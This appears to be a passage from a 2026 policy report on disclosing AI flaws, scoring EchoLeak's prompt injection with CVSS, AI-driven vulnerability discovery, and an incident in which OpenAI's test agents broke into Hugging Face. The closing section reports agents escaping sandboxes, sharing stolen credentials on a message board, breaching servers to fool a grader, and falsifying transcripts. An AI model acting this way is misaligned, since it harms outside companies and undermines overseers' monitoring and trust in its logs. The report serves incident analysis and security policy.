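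People also disagree about what counts as a flaw, for example when sunglasses defeat facial recognition. The workshop conceded that such disagreement isn't unique to AI.

The record since then only partly supports the second difference. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, but in August 2025 it published another flaw of the same type in Copilot's chat, with a score of 8.2, according to *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute. As with Spectre, the EchoLeak repair had probably closed one path without removing the underlying weakness.

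Sinha and colleagues propose recording the two levels separately, as cyber security already does. A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, while a related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists general types of mistake. Prompt injection has had its own CWE entry since 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), but people don't use it consistently. GCVE files EchoLeak under a general category for injection flaws, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) files it under command injection. A count of prompt injections based on the new entry in those records would therefore miss EchoLeak, the best-known case.

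The workshop's participants recommended that AI developers and cyber security staff experiment with extending the existing process to cover AI, and did not conclude that AI needs a separate one.

### What AI companies accept

The fourth difference matters to anyone who finds a flaw, because each company decides which reports it will accept. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the published policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner.

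Of the companies studied, 96, or 36 per cent, had no apparent way to report a flaw. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports, and about 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel.

Where policies did mention AI, Piao and colleagues counted how often they accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

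| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, companies are clearly much more willing to accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule than complaints about what a model says. Someone who has used a prompt injection to read another customer's mail is therefore better off reporting it as unauthorized access to that mail than as a prompt injection.

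The companies' reasons for refusing reports resemble the workshop's four differences. Eight said the problem had no demonstrable security impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that nobody could reproduce the failure reliably. OpenAI wrote in its policy that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a reasonable ground for treating a jailbreak differently from a data leak, but a jailbreak can also harm other people, for example if the user wants help with a weapon.

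Eight companies, including OpenAI, refused reports of AI issues under one scheme but accepted them through a separate form or address, without payment. Anthropic had a bounty programme specifically for jailbreaks that work across many topics. Of 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

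Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into 46 that clarify how to report AI flaws, 115 that are silent about them and 103 that either exclude them or have no reporting channel. Companies that are silent about AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, fixed one in which a prompt injection could run arbitrary code, although its policy didn't mention AI flaws. Policies may have changed since data collection ended in August 2025, as more than 15 companies had updated theirs that year.

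Content problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of them as vulnerabilities. The incident figure is probably inflated, because the database relies on news coverage and a chatbot's offensive remark is more newsworthy than a quiet leak. The researchers recommend separate channels for reporting safety problems so that someone keeps track of them, but they don't ask companies to pay for the reports.

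Many applications also run on another company's model. A finder who gets the travel assistant to misbehave may not know whose model it uses, or whether the fault is in that model or the software around it. Piao and colleagues say the application's maker should pass such reports on or tell finders where to send them.

### Scoring EchoLeak

CVSS version 3.1 converts eight answers about a flaw into a score. Lutra Security reproduces the answers Microsoft gave for EchoLeak.

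| Question | Microsoft's answer | Value | The facts of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 | An email from outside was enough |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | 0.77 | The email had to get past filters, and Copilot had to retrieve it |
| What access does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 | The attacker had no account |
| Must a user take part? | No | 0.85 | The employee clicked on nothing, but did ask Copilot a question |
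| Does the harm spread to a separately controlled system? | Yes | Changes the formula | The flaw was in Copilot, but the data came from mail and files |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 | Internal data could leak |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 | The attacker influenced Copilot's answer |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 | Copilot kept working |

The calculation first combines the three losses:

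*L* = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

When the harm spreads to another system, the impact is

7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

The first four answers give the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3. Any score of 9 or more counts as critical.

The score conveys the main danger well, so even a security team that had never heard of prompt injection would know to take the flaw seriously.

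But the decimal point suggests more precision than the answers justify. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5 for EchoLeak because it judges that the harm did not spread to another system and that integrity was unaffected. The disagreement about spread alone accounts for more than a point. It depends on whether an employee's mailbox is part of the assistant that reads it, and CVSS has no special guidance on that. If Microsoft had counted the employee's question to Copilot as taking part in the attack, its score would have been 8.2. The attack's complexity is just as debatable. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a flaw in GitLab, a service for programmers, that let attackers extract private text by prompt injection. That flaw's scorers rated the complexity as high, and the same rating would have reduced Microsoft's score for EchoLeak to 7.5.

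CVSS doesn't account for the fraction of attempts that succeed, which is one of the most important facts about an attack on a model. An injection that works every time and one that works once in 200 attempts could get the same score. The base score also doesn't depend on how much a particular customer has let Copilot read. CVSS has optional questions for adjusting a score to local circumstances, but a company can answer them only if it knows what its assistant can access.

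The same technique can also do different kinds of damage. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) had three language models rate eight prompt injection attacks under OWASP's scheme, which also covers the attacker's skill and the victim's financial loss. The ratings ranged from medium to critical and suggested that prompt injection harms integrity more than confidentiality. EchoLeak harmed confidentiality more, because the system it attacked had access to private data and a way to send it out. Severity therefore has to be scored for a particular system rather than for prompt injection in general.

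CISA adds assessments to CVE records to help teams decide what to fix first. According to GCVE, CISA recorded no known exploitation of EchoLeak, but judged that the attack could be automated and that its technical impact was total. A company could similarly supplement each CVSS score with the number of attempts and successes, the model's version and the type of weakness. CVSS needs extending for flaws like EchoLeak, but it remains usable because these flaws still involve an attacker and something to steal.

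### A separate centre or a wider CVE

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database for AI flaws, in which each flaw gets an "AI-CVE" number and an entry identifying the affected model. The paper argues that AI systems change and behave unpredictably, and so need more adaptive methods than ordinary software.

A smaller version already exists in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), to which volunteers can submit flaws. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found only 40 public vulnerability entries there, all from 2022 and 2023. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from the general CVE catalogue, dated 2021 to 2025, and classed 1.57 per cent, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those were traditional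 flaws in AI software, which a cyber security team could handle as usual. The remaining third still far outnumbers AVID's entries, although the automatic classification is only approximate.

The CVE Program has tried to decide which AI flaws it should cover. Companies with AI expertise can join it, as the AI security firm HiddenLayer (2023) did when it became a numbering authority. In January 2025 a working group was drafting the programme's position (CVE Board, 2025). By October the group had a draft playbook, and the Board's minutes record its view that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, reports an early distinction in the group's work, under which a prompt injection that only gets past a filter would generally not receive a CVE number, while one that exposes personal data could.

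NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position. It proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE number: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the number would help users fix that specific model. NVIDIA thinks a model almost never qualifies, because every model is open to extraction, adversarial inputs and similar attacks. The one possible exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, since users can identify the bad file and stop using it.

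NVIDIA compares these attacks to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application and not in the database. The comparison is imperfect because a language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query, so some of the fault lies in the model. NVIDIA also publishes models, and its rule would keep most of their weaknesses out of the CVE catalogue. The rule still has a practical justification, because people use CVE numbers to identify what they need to fix, and a number that meant only "this is a language model" would give them nothing to act on.

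NVIDIA's rule leaves a gap for weaknesses that affect many developers at once. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data, and OpenAI fixed the weakness. Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this, but under the rule the flaw would probably have had no CVE number for Google to notice.

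In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know they could use the existing coordinators. Developers who received reports showed little sign of sharing them with competitors. Someone who found an attack that worked on five companies' models had to find and fill in five different forms.

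FLARE-AI is a single form with six required fields. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing evidence of that kind is illegal in many places, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting a submission. For other flaws, it produces a machine-readable report, and the finder chooses which developers, databases and coordinators receive it. CERT/CC and MITRE are among the organisations that helped develop FLARE-AI.

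Sinha and colleagues had cited earlier work by Longpre and others as a call for new, separate disclosure centres, but Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI project connects existing organisations rather than replacing them. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* likewise recommends building standards for AI flaws into CVE, as well as creating a new American centre for sharing information about AI threats. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they acknowledge that smaller developers may struggle to connect to it.

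The case for extending CVE depends on the programme's capacity, which is now in doubt. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of about 70,000 new records in 2026, up from about 48,000 in 2025. SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program* (2026) reports that Katie Noble, a member of the programme's board, worried about its funding and about AI-generated reports. More than 700 people registered for a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July. The forum ended without a clear consensus on how far to change the programme.

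The programme has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. This pilot covers flaws that the companies' models find in software, so it does not settle which flaws in the models themselves should get CVE numbers.

As of late 2026, no separate centre for AI flaws approaches the scale of CVE. A flaw in an AI product can get a CVE number like any other if it exposes data or permits unauthorised actions, but a jailbreak usually can't, and only the developers the finder thinks to tell hear about it.

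## Using AI to find, exploit and repair software flaws

Reports of software flaws are multiplying partly because AI has become good at finding them, including in software that contains no AI. Because AI is used here as a tool rather than being the target, the work falls mainly to cyber security teams. It also matters to anyone who runs an AI system, since these systems are mostly ordinary software.

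### The race from discovery to installation

Someone looking for a flaw reads the code, works out what its programmer assumed, looks for an input that breaks the assumption and runs the program with that input to confirm the flaw. Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain access or do damage. But defenders also often write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and attackers study patches to learn which flaws they repair.

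A patch protects users only once they install it. By convention, people who find a flaw publish it 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, which gives users time to update. Suppose attackers need three days to work out an exploit from a patch, and a user takes 30 days to install it. The user is vulnerable for 27 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to a few hours, that rises to almost 30 days, but a user who installs the patch within a week is vulnerable for less than seven. In this example, the user's delay matters far more than the attackers' speed.

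Installing patches quickly doesn't help against a *zero-day*, a flaw that attackers exploit before the supplier has a patch. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that attackers now exploit flaws much sooner after publication than they did a few years ago. In a growing share of cases, they start on or before the day of publication.

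### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

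Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to find and exploit software flaws. According to Adrian and colleagues, the company attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Mythos succeeded in 84 per cent of exploit-writing tasks for the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2 per cent for the previous best model. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that more than a million automated tests had missed.

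Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of that total, because the details stay secret until users have had time to install patches. The update reports that Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which the update lists among the outside testers, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

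The figures for open-source software are better supported. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were in fact high or critical. Mythos therefore raised few false alarms but often overstated how serious a flaw was. If the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

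Repairs were far behind. Anthropic had reported about 530 of the severe flaws to the people who maintain the code, often volunteers, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The count of patches was taken early in the 90-day window and may have missed some that maintainers released without an announcement, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. It put the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks, which is too low if it covers only finished patches, because the slowest repairs are not yet included.

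Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer elsewhere to do the work. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests patches, fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the project and would move its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

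### What attackers have done with AI

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's supplier and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

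The exploit contained textbook-style formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented CVSS score. These are good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that AI helped with both, partly because of the type of flaw. The programmer had written in an exception that wrongly treated something as trusted. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unchecked inputs, while language models can compare what the code does with what its programmer seems to have intended.

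Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) supports that explanation. A logic bug is behaviour that breaks a program's unstated rules, and automated tools rarely detect it. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best, so a criminal might not need an elaborate system to find one.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two other incidents, both from industry reporting. In June 2026, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory in which several AI agents tested malicious programs against different security products. The agents collected new techniques from published security research, tried them and reported which ones escaped detection. In February, someone with little skill used commercial AI services to attack many devices.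 The attacker got into several of them with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, because those devices had no second check at login.

The laboratory let attackers improve their programs faster than they could have by hand, whereas the February attacker used AI to do something simple on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in the November edition of its tracker that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents.

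### Stolen passwords and missing protections

Many officials and executives think AI distracts organisations from simpler problems. *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reports that Jason Bilnoski, an official in the FBI's cyber division, expects the measures that would have prevented past attacks to prevent those of the next 18 months too. These measures include managing accounts properly, monitoring the edge of the network and requiring a second check at login.

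The February incident fits this view. Adrian and colleagues also note that the vast majority of detected attacks involved no malicious software, because the intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. But this evidence covers only detected attacks, and skilled intruders are harder to detect. An intruder can also use a software flaw to get in and then rely on ordinary accounts.

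The Google case supports both sides. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password, so better protection of passwords would have helped. But it defeated the second check at login, a basic protection that officials recommend.

For most organisations, the officials are probably right about what to do first. A company that lets employees log in with a reused password has a more urgent problem than an undiscovered flaw in its browser. AI makes that problem more urgent, because a person with little skill can now try to break into far more systems. Anthropic has an interest in stressing what is new, yet it too advises network defenders to install patches faster, require a second check at login and keep full logs. The advice is less useful to companies that write software for others, because a customer's strong passwords can't repair a flaw in the supplier's code.

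### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows what happens when AI speeds up discovery alone. Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs can fix 150 flaws a month. While people confirm 100 new flaws a month, the maintainers keep up. If AI raises that to 500, the number left unfixed after *t* months is

(500 − 150) × *t* = 350*t*

which is 2,100 after six months and 4,200 after a year. The next table compares some possible changes.

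| Change | Confirmed each month | Fixed each month | Unfixed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 150 | 4,200 |
| A better tool for finding flaws | 600 | 150 | 5,400 |
| Better checks before code is released | 400 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Twice as many maintainers | 500 | 300 | 2,400 |
| AI drafts the patches | 500 | 450 | 600 |
| AI drafts and better checks | 400 | 450 | 0 |

The figure of 450 assumes that maintainers spend two-thirds of their time writing patches and one-third reviewing and testing them. If AI wrote all the patches, maintainers could handle three times as many flaws. To handle more than that, they would have to review and test patches faster, and bad AI drafts would keep the increase well below threefold.

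Fixing the worst flaws first makes the queue less dangerous, though no shorter. Suppose 100 of the 500 monthly flaws are severe. If maintainers take flaws in random order, about 840 of the 4,200 left after a year will be severe, compared with none if they fix the severe ones first. But they have to know which flaws are severe. If only 62.4 per cent of the flaws labelled severe really are, as with Mythos, the 100 severe flaws each month will be among about 160 labelled severe, more than the maintainers can fix. Independent checks of severity are therefore valuable even when nearly every report is real.

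AI may not keep finding flaws at this rate, because old code contains a limited number of them. If the programs contain 6,000 flaws that AI can find, the search will be over in a year, but the maintainers will need another 28 months to fix the remaining 4,200. These flaws predate the AI search, but an attacker with a comparable model could find many of them during those months.

Cyber security's routine of checking, reporting and patching also works for flaws found by AI, since most of them are ordinary flaws. But it needs a longer timetable and more staff, because a 90-day deadline works only if the people who receive a report have time to act on it.

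### Proofs that a program cannot crash

Formal verification avoids part of this queue by proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. The proof is based on the program's instructions and covers every possible input. Ordinary testing can't do this because there are too many inputs to try. In fuzzing, a common form of testing, a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. An input of only eight bytes has 256⁸ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a computer that tried a million every second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

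Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification, in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The team chose libraries that Google already tests by fuzzing, and converted the existing tests into statements to prove. For a test program *P*, the statement was roughly

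for every input *x* smaller than 64 megabytes, *P*(*x*) finishes normally.

Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step. Users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects any proof with a gap in it. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, according to a Russian account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A proof can't succeed if the program can crash, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files.

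The proofs cover only 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), or about two for each library. They don't cover code that the tests never call. They also apply only to the libraries as compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common in servers and laptops than x86 or Arm. A compiler produces different instructions for each type, so a proof for one doesn't automatically apply to another.

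Other teams have started verifying programs compiled for common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering one complete x86 program running under Linux. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal as compiled for Arm processors.

The most important limit of a proof is that it covers only the property someone chose to state. A program that has been proved not to crash can still do the wrong thing. The program with the flaw that Google found criminals exploiting would have passed a no-crash proof, because it did what its programmer had written. To rule out that flaw, someone would have had to state that nobody may log in without the second check, and then prove it.

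The Signal project proved statements of this more demanding kind, for example that the protocol authenticates the people who use it. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. The proof checker can't check whether those lines are right, so people have to read them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells that expertise, but the argument holds regardless.

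Lohn points out that even a superintelligent AI could not directly break software with a correct proof. It would have to attack an assumption the proof relies on, such as the reliability of the hardware. Defenders can focus on protecting a few assumptions instead of the whole program. This makes proofs most attractive for small pieces of code that many other programs rely on and whose correct behaviour is easy to state. A language model is a poor candidate because nobody can yet write down precisely how it should respond to every email.

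### Shared software in finance

Banks share cloud services, operating systems and open-source libraries. If each of 100 banks has a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage in a given month, an average of one bank a month has an outage. The chance that all 100 fail in the same month is practically zero if their systems are independent, but 1 per cent if the whole risk comes from one component that they all use. The average is the same in both cases, but when the shared component fails, customers can't switch to a bank that works.

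Adrian and colleagues see this as the main danger to financial stability. They worry mainly that AI will help attackers find a flaw in common software and use it against many institutions before anyone can respond, and less that it will invent new kinds of attack. The same risk arises when many institutions depend on a few suppliers of cloud computing or AI. Failures of Europe's TARGET payment services in 2025 and the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 had already shown that an operational fault can affect financial markets.

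Poorer countries use the same software as the rest of the world but often have fewer people to install patches, and they rely more on small suppliers that patch slowly. They have a partial advantage in that AI is less effective against custom-built systems than against common ones. Using less common software could therefore reduce the risk of many systems failing at once, but it also leaves fewer people to maintain each program.

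Since patches will sometimes arrive too late, Adrian and colleagues strongly emphasise limiting how far an intruder can get. A bank can divide its network into sections, recheck permissions between them and practise restoring its systems. These are ordinary cyber security measures, and they work whether a person or an AI found the way in.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Lohn examined this question by collecting arguments from earlier writing on cyber conflict, nine for the view that attackers have the advantage and nine for the view that defenders do. Lohn added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had compiled. Lohn then asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument at several levels of progress, from fallible assistants to systems limited only by mathematics and computing power.

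The next table applies the same question to four of the 18 arguments, using the evidence from 2026.

| Argument | Favours | What AI may change |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need only one success | Attack | One person can make many more attempts |
| Defence has more bureaucracy | Attack | AI finds flaws quickly, but approvals and volunteer repairs stay slow |
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defence | Owners can scan old code, rewrite it or prove parts of it safe |
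| There are more defenders than attackers | Defence | AI agents can make up for a shortage of skilled people on either side |

Lohn predicted 44 effects on the cyber domain but gave no overall verdict. AI helps attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and it leaves some things unchanged. The effects also differ between organizations. A large bank may become safer with tools that a small clinic can't afford, while both face more attacks.

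The "balance" between attackers and defenders can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how much inconvenience people put up with to stay safe. These measures can favour different sides, for example if AI makes attacks cheaper but better software makes them less harmful. Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and argues that it is more useful to look for ways to shift the balance towards defence than to decide who is ahead.

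*The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, gives three reasons why the cyber catastrophes predicted around 2010 never came. First, societies rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in 2023, for example, the planes already in the air landed safely. Second, only a few states had the most destructive tools, and they had reasons for restraint. Third, defenders could use the same tools as attackers. According to the essay, AI is likely to weaken the second reason most, because groups with less to lose may acquire capabilities that once took a state years to build.

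Project Glasswing tried to delay this by giving defenders a strong model first. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Adrian and colleagues report that OpenAI announced cyber security models with broadly similar capabilities shortly after Mythos. Restricted access therefore gives defenders a lead of just months, which helps only if they use the time to install repairs.

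### Security teams that use AI

Defenders also use AI for work other than finding flaws. GAO lists analysing network traffic and searching large amounts of information about a network as examples. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

A cyber security team that adopts these tools has to protect them from attack, so AI security becomes part of its work. An agent that scans code reads comments and documents written by strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. The agent may also have access to unpublished flaws, which an attacker would want. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that criminals have tampered with AI software packages to reach the wider networks of the companies that use them.

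It is also hard to know how good the tools are. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Mythos scored 100 per cent on Cybench, a standard test, so Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

GAO's 16 options for policymakers include checking a tool's output before and during use, keeping a rule-based or manual alternative in case the tool fails, and requiring a person to authorise any action with serious consequences. Waiting for authorisation conflicts with the need for speed, because an approval that takes an hour could come after an intruder has reached other computers. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from CrowdStrike, a security company, that put the average time for an intruder to move from the first computer to others at 29 minutes in 2025, down 65 per cent in a year.

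A company can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which actions are easy to undo. Its AI tool could disconnect an employee's laptop immediately, because a mistake would at worst annoy the employee. A person should still approve deleting data or shutting down a payment system.

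## Responding when an AI agent breaks into a system

An AI agent that can find and exploit software flaws may also do so without being asked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In cyber security, the routine response to a break-in is to detect the intruder, limit the damage, remove the intruder, restore the systems and report what happened. Hugging Face followed this routine much as it would have after any other attack. OpenAI was in a less familiar position because its own agents were the intruders.

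### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part in the break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, and an internal research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

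Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access. It could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Every agent could reach Artifactory, and at first many logged in with the same credential.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, and these agents rarely gave up.

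### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in Artifactory, which became a message board | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access |
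| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the network | Traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the administrator access, took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Resumed the tests on 7 July |

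The decision on 27 June to let the run continue was probably the most harmful. Two weeks before the breach, responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages and using Artifactory to move through the network. They may have let the run continue because scanning a network looks normal during a hacking test. A bank that saw the same traffic would not have had that reason to think it was harmless.

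The repair in early July failed for a different reason. Staff responded as they would to an ordinary intrusion, fixing the flaws they had found and then restarting the tests whose agents had broken in. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet by another route. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

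### What the agents breached

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers. The agents took full control of at least one machine, copied more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also misused an account at an unnamed storage service and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, though investigators found no breach of either company's own systems.

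The agents also broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. These actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach, but they show that the clean-up had missed material an intruder could reuse.

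OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in about five days. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

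The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the test's automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. The difference matters for prevention because moving the solutions somewhere safer would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but wouldn't stop agents that were trying to learn about the scorer.

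Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway. The transcripts therefore only partly support Fortune's (2026) July report, which said the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The accounts also appear to conflict on whether the agents tampered with evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, by making one command look like another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may describe different records. Either way, investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent can't write to, as they would if a human intruder might have edited the logs.

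The outside check was valuable but narrow. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and did not investigate the events of May or OpenAI's response. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the researchers acknowledge they worried that treating the company harshly might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

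### How the two companies responded

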